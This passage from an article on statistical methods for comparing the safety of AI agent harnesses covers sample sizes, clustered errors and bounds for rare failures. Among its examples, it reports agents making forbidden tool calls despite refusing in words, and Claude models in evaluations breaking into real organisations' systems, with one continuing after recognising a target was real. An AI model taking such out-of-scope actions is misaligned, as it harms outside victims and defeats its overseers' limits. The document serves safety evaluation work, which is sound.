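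Each run also needs a fresh environment, with new copies of the files, databases and accounts and no trace of earlier runs. If one run deletes the customer records, the next can't delete them again, so its clean result isn't evidence of safety. An unsafe run can also make another more likely, as when agents in AISI's hacking challenge used accounts left by an earlier agent. Caching is harder to notice. If the provider or the test software returns a stored answer to an identical request, four runs may be four copies of one run. Zhou and colleagues assume that runs are independent, and say that caching or changes in how a provider serves a model would break that assumption.

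### Tests with a known answer

A team can check its method on comparisons where it already knows the answer. It can compare harness A with itself, which should show no difference, and with a deliberately weakened version, which should show one. Kaplan compares this to checking a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing an object known to be 100 grams.

Kaplan's instrument is a set of questions for testing whether fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, has changed how a model tends to behave. The questions test whether the model turns down resources it doesn't need, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. In the null test, 40 combinations of model and settings each answered every question twice. About two of the 40 95% intervals for the difference between the two runs should exclude zero by chance. Two did for the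 questions about resources, one for those about being stopped or modified, and none for those about harmful requests, so the intervals produced no more false positives than expected.

To check that the test could detect a known change, Kaplan fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. Kaplan compared it with the same model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, so that the effect of fine-tuning itself would cancel out. The share of replies that turned down unneeded resources fell by 12 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 17, so the test detected the change.

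Kaplan then varied the share of harmful answers in the training data. At 75% harmful, the instrument detected no change when the model reasoned before replying, but the same model was 30 points worse with reasoning switched off. A successful check therefore shows only that the method works in the configuration tested. Kaplan studied chat models answering questions and did not test a change of harness, but the two checks are easy to apply to harness changes.

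In the running example, the team would run the 300 scenarios four times under A and then four more times, handling the second set exactly as it plans to handle B's runs. The two totals would typically differ by about 10 failures, and by more than 20 only about one time in twenty. A gap of 40 would suggest that something other than the harness differs between the two sets. This check works only if the two sets of A runs differ in every way that A's and B's runs will, apart from the harness. Kaplan's unmodified model gave results that differed by up to about three points between server instances, as much as the improvement the team hopes to find. Running that model in every session as a control revealed the problem.

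One comparison of A with itself is a weak check, because a faulty method that raises false alarms 20% of the time will still pass four times out of five. A team that tests harness changes regularly can include a second copy of A in each test and count the false alarms over many tests. Even then, the check doesn't show whether the intervals are wide enough to account for the choice of scenarios, because both copies have the same true failure rate in every scenario the team could have written.

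A weakened harness should be only slightly worse than A, because even a poor test would detect the removal of every restriction. The team can control the size of the difference by removing A's restrictions in only a randomly chosen share of the runs. If A without its restrictions fails in 20% of runs, using that version in a quarter of the runs gives an overall failure rate of 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 20% = 11%, three points above A's. The test should detect a difference of this size at a rate close to its stated power.

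### How many scenarios

Miller gives a formula for the number of scenarios. For each scenario, the team takes the average result under B minus the average under A. The variance of this difference has three parts. The true difference between the harnesses varies from scenario to scenario, with variance ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), where the covariance measures how far the same scenarios are risky under both. Chance adds σ_A²/K for A's runs and σ_B²/K for B's, where σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances within a scenario. The standard error of the average difference over n independent scenarios is therefore

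SE = √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

At a 5% significance level, the test declares a difference if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This multiple is z_{α/2}, where α is the significance level. Suppose the true difference has size δ. The estimates then scatter around δ, and 80% of them are larger than δ − 0.84 SE. The 0.84 is z_β, where β is the 20% chance of missing the difference. For 80% of the estimates to cross the line, δ − 0.84 SE has to equal 1.96 SE, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE. Substituting the expression for SE and solving for n gives

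n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

The example has ω² = 0.020, σ_A² = 0.044, σ_B² = 0.0285 and δ = 0.03. Before rounding, these values give the following requirements.

| Runs per scenario under each harness | Independent scenarios needed | Total runs per harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 809 | 809 |
| 2 | 492 | 984 |
| 4 | 334 | 1,336 |
| 10 | 239 | 2,390 |
| No limit | 175 | – |

The team needs at least 175 scenarios, however many times it runs each one, because repeats don't reduce ω². For a claim about only the 300 scenarios, ω² drops out of the formula and three runs of each would be enough.

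Repeats help much more here than they did for Zhou and colleagues, who calculate that unlimited repeats would narrow their intervals by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. About 80% of their problems came out the same way in all five runs, so there was little random variation to average out. Their figures also describe a single model's score. A comparison on shared scenarios cancels much of the variation in difficulty between scenarios, so random variation between runs makes up a larger share of what remains.

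The total number of runs is lowest with one run per scenario. Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude that a fixed number of runs is best spread over as many different tasks as possible. But a good safety scenario takes work to write and check. A formula adapted from Zhou and colleagues for comparing two harnesses gives the best number of runs per scenario under each harness as √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² × c), where c is the cost of adding a scenario divided by the cost of running it once under each harness. With the example's variances, four runs are best if c is a little over four. At least some scenarios need two runs regardless, because you can't separate the two kinds of noise with only one run of each.

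The choice of δ matters more than any of this, since n depends on its square. It should be the smallest improvement that would affect the decision. A pilot's result is a poor guide to δ, particularly if the team went ahead because that result looked good. Kaplan's preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points on one set of questions. A larger run, done because of that result, used new questions and showed a drop of 12 points. The formula also works for non-inferiority if the margin replaces δ and the two harnesses are actually equally safe. With the same variances and four runs per scenario, a margin of one point requires about 3,000 scenarios.

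### Scenarios from the same family

The figures above assume independent scenarios, but the team's 300 come in families of five. If B's check catches the dangerous command in one scenario, it will probably catch it in the others built from the same template, so each of those adds less information than an unrelated scenario would. With families of size m whose differences correlate at ρ, the number of scenarios needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For families of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, which raises the number needed at four runs per scenario from 334 to about 734. The correlation of 0.3 is illustrative but not extreme. In Kaplan's data, where each question had six paraphrases, the factor ranged from 0.9 to 3.0.

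The team's 300 scenarios are therefore far too few. If B cuts the failure rate by three points, the planned test has only about a 43% chance of detecting the drop. The smallest drop it has an 80% chance of detecting is 4.7 points. If its budget allows, the team could double its runs to 2,400 per harness in three ways.

| Use of 1,200 more runs per harness | Smallest drop detected 80% of the time |
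|---|---|
| Run the same 300 scenarios eight times each | 4.4 points |
| Add five more scenarios to each of the 60 families | 4.3 points |
| Add 60 new families of five scenarios | 3.3 points |

Adding new scenario families helps by far the most. Even unlimited repeats of the original 300 scenarios would lower the figure only to 4.2 points, assuming that random variation in one scenario is independent of random variation in another. To reach three points at four runs per scenario, the team needs about 147 families of five scenarios, or 334 scenarios if each has its own family. Variants of a template take little work to write, but a team that counts them as full scenarios will think its test is much more sensitive than it is.

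The quality of the tasks matters as well as their number. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses results for 54 language models across several benchmarks and scaffolds, warns in its subtitle that more tasks won't always fix an agent leaderboard. It suggests that, once the models are reasonably diverse, better benchmarks, repeated tasks and more overlap between scaffolds may improve reliability more than adding models with only a few results each. That advice is about ranking many models. Comparing two harnesses is simpler, but a team doing so would also gain little from 60 new families if half of them had broken tasks.

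### When failures are rarer

A failure rate can drop by three points only if it starts at three percent or higher. For rarer failures, it makes more sense to ask how many runs it takes to detect a halving of the rate. In the simplest case, no two runs use the same scenario, even across harnesses, so K is 1 and the covariance is zero. The variances in Miller's formula then add up to p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the two failure rates. The table uses a 5% significance level and 80% power, as before.

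| Failure rate under A | Failure rate under B | Independent runs needed per harness | Expected failures, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | 39 and 20 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | about 471,000 | 47 and 24 |

When failures are rare, a team needs to see about 47 of them under the old harness to detect a halving of the failure rate. That number hardly changes from row to row, so the number of runs per harness is roughly 47 divided by the old failure rate. Kaplan reaches a similar conclusion about published rates of misalignment in open models, which are often below 1%. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, but some studies get all their replies from a handful of questions.

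Larger changes take fewer runs to detect, but even a large change in the rate of catastrophic failures takes more runs than the team has. In the earlier example, harness B raised that rate from 0.01% to 0.05%. By the same formula, detecting this fivefold increase takes about 29,000 independent runs of each harness, and the team has 1,200 runs from 60 families.

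## Testing the difference in failure rates

Suppose the team goes ahead with its original plan despite the low power, and gets the invented results given at the start: 96 failures in 1,200 runs under harness A and 60 in 1,200 under harness B. The failure rate is 3.0 percentage points lower under B. The same transcripts can give a p-value of 0.003 or 0.08, depending on which results the team treats as independent.

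### Four standard errors for one difference

The simplest analysis treats every run as independent. With N runs under each harness, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/N + p_B(1 − p_B)/N)

If A fails 8% of the time, B fails 5% of the time, and N = 1,200, the standard error of the difference is 1.00 percentage points. The 95% interval for B's rate minus A's runs from −5.0 to −1.0 points, so B looks clearly safer.

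But repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. To allow for this, the team can average the four runs and treat each scenario as one result:

SE = √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

Here n is the number of scenarios (300), and s_A² and s_B² are the variances of the scenario averages, which are 0.0405 and 0.0261 in the example. The standard error rises to 1.49 points, and the interval widens to between −5.9 and −0.1 points.

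That formula would also suit a test in which A and B faced different scenarios. They faced the same ones, so the team can use the paired difference for each scenario, d_i, which is B's average minus A's:

SE = √(s_d²/n)

The variance of the paired differences, s_d², equals s_A² + s_B² − 2Cov(A, B). If a scenario is risky under both harnesses, much of its risk cancels in d_i. In the example s_d² is 0.0382, so the standard error falls to 1.13 points and the interval is −5.2 to −0.8. Miller gives an equivalent formula for anyone who has only the summary figures:

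SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

With standard errors of 1.16 and 0.93 points and a correlation of 0.44, this also gives a standard error of 1.13 points for the difference. The planning correlation of 0.6 was for the scenarios' true chances of failure. The correlation here is lower because four runs per scenario give only a noisy estimate of those chances.

The paired formula still assumes that the 300 scenarios are independent, although they come in families of five. Miller's formula for paired and clustered data drops this assumption. It can be written as

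SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c (Σ_i (d_i − d̄))²)

where d̄ is the average difference, the inner sum runs over the scenarios in family c, and the outer sum runs over families. The formula adds up the deviations within a family before squaring them. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel. If B's check helps with all five scenarios in one family and none in another, they pile up, and the standard error grows. In the example it is 1.67 points.

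The team is estimating this variation from only 60 families, so it should multiply the standard error by 2.00, from the t distribution with 59 degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is then about −6.4 to +0.4.

| What the analysis treats as independent | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1.00 | −5.0 to −1.0 | 0.003 |
| Scenarios, A and B unpaired | 1.49 | −5.9 to −0.1 | 0.04 |
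| Scenarios, A and B paired | 1.13 | −5.2 to −0.8 | 0.008 |
| Families, A and B paired | 1.67 | −6.4 to +0.4 | 0.08 |

When all families are the same size, an easier method gives almost exactly the same answer. The team averages the five paired differences in each family and treats the 60 averages as independent observations. Their standard deviation is 12.97 points, and dividing it by √60 gives a standard error of 1.67 points.

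### Why the family analysis is the right one here

A release decision requires a conclusion about similar scenarios in general, not just the ones tested. Only the analysis by family accounts for the uncertainty that comes from which scenario families the team happened to write.

For a claim about these 300 scenarios alone, the standard error is only 0.78 points and the interval is −4.5 to −1.5. So the team has good evidence that B is safer on these scenarios and weaker evidence that it is safer on similar ones. Treating all the runs as independent is incorrect for both claims.

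Grouping matters more on some tests than on others. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The team can't know in advance which of these tests its own families will resemble, but computing the clustered error takes almost no effort.

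Clustered standard errors become too small when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. Each simulated test had 100 problems, drawn from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates. As the number of templates fell, the typical chance error in the score grew from 2.7 to 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about equally wide, so the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Intervals computed by resampling whole templates did better, containing the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10.

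With 60 families, the team probably doesn't need a small-sample correction, but with 10 it would. Qiu names two, CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap, though both still depend on the few clusters in the sample. The team could instead estimate the correlation within families from earlier results and widen the interval accordingly. With this method, Qiu's intervals for the maths problems contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time, even with 10 templates.

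Qiu also shows that some groupings don't add chance error. In a maths test, treating the problems as independent gave intervals that were far too narrow when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, but the method was fine when the mix was fixed. So if the team always includes 150 routine and 150 hostile scenarios, the difference between the two kinds isn't chance error, and the team should measure each family's deviation from the average for its own kind.

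### Choosing a test

The intervals above work for most comparisons with many families and a fair number of failures. Other tests suit smaller or more awkward data, but several assume independence, which is easy to miss.

**McNemar's test** applies when each scenario is run once under each harness and each run either fails or doesn't. It uses only the scenarios where the two results differ. The hasty team's single pass had 24 failures under A and 15 under B. If five scenarios failed under both, then 19 failed only under A and 10 only under B. If the harnesses were equally safe, each of these 29 scenarios would be as likely to have failed under A as under B, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 10 would then happen about 14% of the time, so the p-value is 0.14.

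The test assumes independent scenarios, so it doesn't suit a team whose scenarios fall into related groups. It also can't use four runs per scenario unless the team first reduces the four results to a single yes or no, which loses information.

**Fisher's exact test** is for unpaired, independent runs with few failures. It takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between the harnesses. It doesn't rely on a normal approximation, and its false-positive rate can't exceed the chosen significance level, but it tends to be too cautious. On the hasty team's totals, it gives a p-value of about 0.19, compared with about 0.14 for a test that uses the normal approximation. Applying it to all 2,400 runs of the full test would be a mistake, because its p-values are exact only if the runs are independent.

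**A permutation test** can account for scenarios being grouped into families. If the check makes no difference, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary. The team tosses a coin for each family and, on heads, swaps the labels on all its runs, which reverses the sign of that family's difference. It then recalculates the overall difference and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as large, in either direction, as the observed difference of 3.0 points. The team has to swap the labels for a whole family at once, because swapping them scenario by scenario would assume that scenarios are independent.

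With very few families, this test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. With five families, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, which is the result when B beats A in all five.

**A family-level bootstrap** gives an interval instead of a p-value. The team draws 60 families at random from its 60, allowing repeats, keeps all 40 runs of each family together, and calculates the difference in failure rates. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, which seems right. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the ratio of B's failure rate to A's or a score weighted by severity.

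**A hierarchical Bayesian model** assumes that each family has its own failure rates, drawn from a common distribution that the model also estimates. If a family has extreme results from only a few runs, the model pulls its estimates towards the average. The model needs a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. It gives the probability that B is safer, which a p-value does not. With a flat prior, the example's estimate and standard error imply a probability of roughly 96%. That sounds much stronger than the p-value of 0.08, but it reflects the same evidence.

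The prior matters most when failures are few. If a harness fails in two of 300 runs, a prior that treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely raises the estimate from 0.7% to 1.0%.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that saves a team from programming all this itself. The library takes a table of results for each test item and returns confidence intervals and significance tests. It includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters and McNemar's test, using the exact version when fewer than 25 pairs disagree. Chandrahas checked the routines against an established statistics package or by working through every possible case. The library's paired permutation test swaps labels item by item, so a team with families of equal size should enter one average per family instead of one row per scenario.

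Chandrahas also reanalysed published scores for nine language models, but had to use an unpaired test because only the totals were public. Publishing results for each scenario would let others run the more powerful paired test.

### How far to trust the normal approximation

The 1.96 in a confidence interval comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Researchers disagree about how many results are enough. Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations generally, provided they have many questions, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reply in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialised tests have only tens or hundreds of questions, and that the usual intervals are too narrow for them.

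Their evidence is a simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each rate, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, normal intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did well.

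Intervals were less reliable in more complicated designs. With small clustered samples, even intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors contained the true value too rarely, and only a Bayesian model with clusters gave intervals that contained it at the right rate at every sample size. In paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method performed poorly with small samples.

The main simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues gave it the same distribution of success rates that had generated the data, which no real analyst would know. When they repeated the simulations with mismatched distributions, Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than normal ones. The two corrections that Qiu names are non-Bayesian and were designed for small numbers of clusters, so Bowyer and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that they know of no readily available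 non-Bayesian methods for clustered data of this kind.

Still, the shortfall in the normal intervals is real, and the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, and say they don't dispute it when its assumptions hold. They argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large samples.

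The warning applies to the team in the running example because its relevant sample size is 60 families, not 1,200 runs. The t multiplier partly corrects for this, and a permutation test by family is an easy way to check the result. But grouping the runs correctly matters much more than which of these methods the team uses. An interval that contains the true difference 92.5% of the time instead of 95% is about 10% too narrow, while treating the team's runs as independent makes the interval about 40% too narrow.

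### What a non-significant result leaves open

The p-value of 0.08 means that the team can't claim, at the 5% level it chose, that B is safer on scenarios like these, but B may still make a difference. The interval runs from a 6.4-point fall in the failure rate, which would eliminate most of A's failures, to a 0.4-point rise. The data fit a three-point fall better than either no change or a six-point fall. The planned test had only about a 43% chance of detecting a true three-point fall, so it was more likely than not to miss an improvement of that size.

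A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, would give a p-value of 0.04. A team could use that result if it had planned a one-sided test at the 5% level, but switching to one after seeing a p-value of 0.08 doubles the rate of false claims the team is willing to accept.

The same interval does support the weaker claim that B is less than one point worse on safety. If the plan set a non-inferiority margin of one point, B passes, because the largest rise in the failure rate within the interval is 0.4 points.

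Usefulness needs a separate test. Suppose the agent completes 71% of its tasks under A and 70% under B, with a standard error of 1.1 points for the difference, again paired and clustered by family. The fall is far from significant (p is about 0.36), but that doesn't show that the check leaves task completion unchanged.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that B is worse by at least the margin, and the team has to rule that out. With a margin of three points, the test statistic is

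z = (d + m)/SE = (−1 + 3)/1.1 = 1.82

This exceeds 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so B passes. Equivalently, the one-sided 95% lower bound is −1 − 1.645 × 1.1 = −2.8 points, which is inside the margin.

B passes narrowly. It would fail with the two-point margin that the team considered earlier. It would also fail at the stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, which drug regulators usually require, because the lower bound would then be −3.2.

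An equivalence test adds a second one-sided test, to rule out that B is better by more than the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. Here that interval is −2.8 to +0.8, so task completion under the two harnesses is equivalent to within three points but not to within two.

### Two published comparisons

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in words still carry it out through their tools. They ran six models in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and varied two parts of the harness, the system prompt and a set of rules for tool calls. The system prompt was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The rules did nothing, silently logged forbidden tool calls or blocked them.

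The safety prompt raised the share of runs with no forbidden tool call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each test had about 252 runs per cell, enough to detect a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points with 80% power. The published rates, however, pool about 756 runs.

These calculations treat the runs as independent. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that the three repeats of each configuration are correlated, so their standard errors are too small. As a check, they repeated the test using one randomly chosen run per configuration, about 84 per cell. Of the 16 differences that were significant after a correction for multiple tests, 13 remained significant, including the effect of the safety prompt on all six models.

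The check is reassuring but incomplete. Each cell covers only 42 scenarios, and the remaining runs still include two wordings of each. The test also ignores that all prompts were tested on the same scenarios, which probably makes the standard errors too large. These problems matter little for GPT-5.2, because its 42-point gain would be significant even if the true standard error were three times the calculated one. With 252 runs per cell, Claude's 15-point gain would not be significant if the standard error were that much larger.

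The blocking rules are closer to harness B's check, and their effects were small. Cartagena and Teixeira compared how often models attempted forbidden calls with and without blocking. No model showed a significant difference, and the largest gap was 4.5 points. At their sample size, and with the 30% baseline they used to calculate power, the 95% interval around that gap would extend about eight points on either side. They correctly say that they can't rule out a smaller deterrent effect, but elsewhere they write that models attempt forbidden calls "at the same rate" with or without enforcement. An equivalence test with a margin of, say, three points would not have supported that claim.

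Under the neutral prompt, the rules did reduce the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to private data appearing in the model's answer, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. A team that counted only attempts would have concluded that the rules had no effect.

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues handled repeated runs better in *Mid-Harness* (2026). With their change, the harness gets several possible commands from the model at each step, and a verifier picks one before anything runs. They ran 98 terminal tasks three times each, with three sizes of model and two kinds of verifier. They measured task success, which they say explicitly doesn't establish whether the commands are safe.

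For each task, Kang and colleagues took the difference between the two success rates, then resampled the 98 tasks 100,000 times, keeping each task's runs together. The estimated success rate was higher with the new harness in all six comparisons, by between 2.0 and 7.1 points, but four of the six intervals included zero. For the middle-sized model acting as its own verifier, the gain was 4.8 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 10.2. They consider this inconclusive, not evidence of no improvement, and say the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a substantial gain.

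Six positive results out of six are weaker evidence than the 1-in-64 chance of six fair coins all landing heads would suggest, because the comparisons aren't independent. All six use the same 98 tasks, and the two verifiers for each model are compared with the same baseline runs. If those baseline runs failed unusually often by chance, both verifiers would look good.

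## Comparing harnesses when failures are rare or absent

All the tests so far compare numbers of failures, but a test may produce no catastrophic failures to compare. At the catastrophic failure rates assumed earlier, 0.01% under harness A and 0.05% under harness B, the most likely result of the team's test is no catastrophic failures under either harness. The usual formula then gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/1,200) = 0 and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 1,200 runs without a catastrophe don't prove that one can't happen.

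### What a clean record rules out

It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If every run independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n runs with no failures, 3/n is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.

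For 1,200 runs without a failure, the limit is about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. That is 25 times the rate assumed for A and five times the rate assumed for B, so the test can't rule out either rate. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run failed, the team would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure.

The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, works for any number of failures. For k failures in n runs, its upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time.

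| Failures in 1,200 independent runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.31% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.002% to 0.46% |
| 2 | 0.17% | 0.02% to 0.60% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 0.14% to 0.97% |

The upper limit when there are no failures is 0.31% here rather than 0.25% because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If runs are independent, exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, however rare failures are. They are usually a little wider than necessary, but that is a minor drawback compared with an interval of zero width.

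### Clean runs from related scenarios

The team's runs come from only 60 scenario families, so they are weaker evidence of safety than 1,200 independent runs would be. Suppose 1% of all the families the team could have written contain a trap that makes the agent fail every time, and the agent never fails in the others. The true failure rate is then 1%, four times the limit from the rule of three. But the chance that none of the team's 60 families contains the trap, and so that the team sees no failures, is 0.99^60, or about 55%.

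One way to adjust the bound is to divide the number of runs by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ from the sample-size calculation. If the four runs of each scenario correlate at 0.4, as the example assumes for ordinary failures, the factor is 2.2. The 1,200 runs then count as about 545 independent runs, and the limit rises to 0.55%. Correlation within families would raise the limit further.

A clean record can't be used to estimate the correlation within families, because every family has the same result. The team has to take an estimate from other data, and catastrophes may cluster more than ordinary failures do. If there is no such data, the team can count each family as a single observation. Sixty clean families then give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%, on the share of families that would produce any failure in 20 runs. The average failure rate per run can't be higher than that share,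 so the limit also applies to the failure rate, however strong the correlation within families, provided the families are independent of each other. The same clean record can therefore support a limit anywhere between 0.25% and 4.9%, depending on the correlation.

### Why two clean records don't rank two harnesses

If A and B both have clean records over the same 1,200 scenario runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is the same for both, and either could be many times more dangerous than the other. A longer clean record also doesn't mean a harness is safer. If A has gone 30,000 live runs without a catastrophe and B has gone 1,200 test runs, the limits are 0.01% and 0.25%. The limits differ because the team has run A more often, and B's true rate may well be lower than A's.

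To rank the two, the team needs some failures. When failures are rare and both harnesses have the same number of independent runs, the coin-toss argument behind McNemar's test applies to the failures themselves, since each is as likely to have come from A as from B if the harnesses are equally safe. More generally, a failure comes from A with probability

p_A / (p_A + p_B)

which is one half when the two rates are equal. With five failures under A and none under B, the chance of a split this uneven in either direction is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625. With six against none it is 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031. Six to nothing is therefore the smallest clean sweep that reaches the 5% level in a two-sided test.

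| Failures under B | Fewest failures under A for p < 0.05 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

The table omits the number of runs because the p-value doesn't depend on it when both harnesses have the same number. Five failures to none gives the same p-value whether each harness had 1,200 runs or a million, since the runs without failures show how rare failures are but not which harness fails more often. If A had twice as many runs as B and the two were equally safe, each failure would have a two-thirds chance of being A's. Fisher's exact test gives almost the same p-values when failures are this rare.

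Even a statistically significant result leaves the size of the improvement very uncertain. If A fails six times and B never fails, the 95% interval for B's failure rate runs from zero to 85% of A's.

Getting six failures can take many runs. Suppose that B eliminates catastrophes entirely and that A's rate is 1 in 10,000. For an 80% chance of seeing at least six failures under A, the team needs enough runs to expect about eight, which means 79,000 runs of each harness. The failures also have to be independent, because six failures from one broken scenario provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one independent failure than of six.

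### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three severe failures, found by searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In each incident, a model told to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text broke into a real organisation's systems instead.

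If the incidents are treated as independent, three in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.2. If Anthropic then changed its harness and ran a second batch of the same size without an incident, the one-sided p-value would be 0.125, which is weak evidence that the change helped. Detecting a halving of the rate would take roughly 47 failures under the old harness, or about 2.2 million runs per harness.

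These figures depend on what counts as a case. The three incidents involved six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs of one evaluation. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate to 4.3 per 100,000. If the second batch had no failures, the split would then be six to none, with a two-sided p-value of 0.031, and Anthropic could claim a significant improvement. That claim would be wrong because the four runs largely repeat one accident, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website.

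Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident, from January, which brings the total to seven runs. It was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic hasn't said how large that set was, so nobody outside the company can calculate a corrected rate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Four in 481 million isn't the corrected rate either, because the wider collection includes many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training environments and logs from subagents.

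A more serious problem is that the incidents weren't independent. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside company, Irregular, which tests models for AI developers. In each, the model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from three developers, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, and OpenAI also blames a misconfigured environment.

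Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* goes further and describes all the disclosures as one underlying issue that came from a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and its description is probably the better guide to its own cases, because Irregular's account deals mostly with the company whose name matched. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that several incidents can share a cause and still be several incidents. He is right about the harm, since each break-in had its own victim, but the shared cause matters more than the number of victims for estimating a rate. The relevant sample size is closer to the number of separately configured environments, which neither company has published, than to 141,006.

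This also makes a second batch with no incidents hard to interpret. If someone had closed the internet connection between the batches, the count would be zero with any model and any harness. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A rate of 2 per 100,000 is therefore a poor measure of how a model behaves when it is able to act outside its permitted scope. When Anthropic built a simulated task whose only solution lay outside that scope, Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

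Single incidents are no better for ranking models. In July, Anthropic noted that only the most recent of its three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. When Anthropic later restarted that model from points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations, so the warning was justified.

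### How far testing can go

Engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli start from the same formula as the rule of three. They consider flight-control software that can have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it fails would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

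They also consider getting around this by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. A team that patches its harness after every failure has the same problem. It also can't simply add up clean runs across versions, because the runs before a patch tested a different harness.

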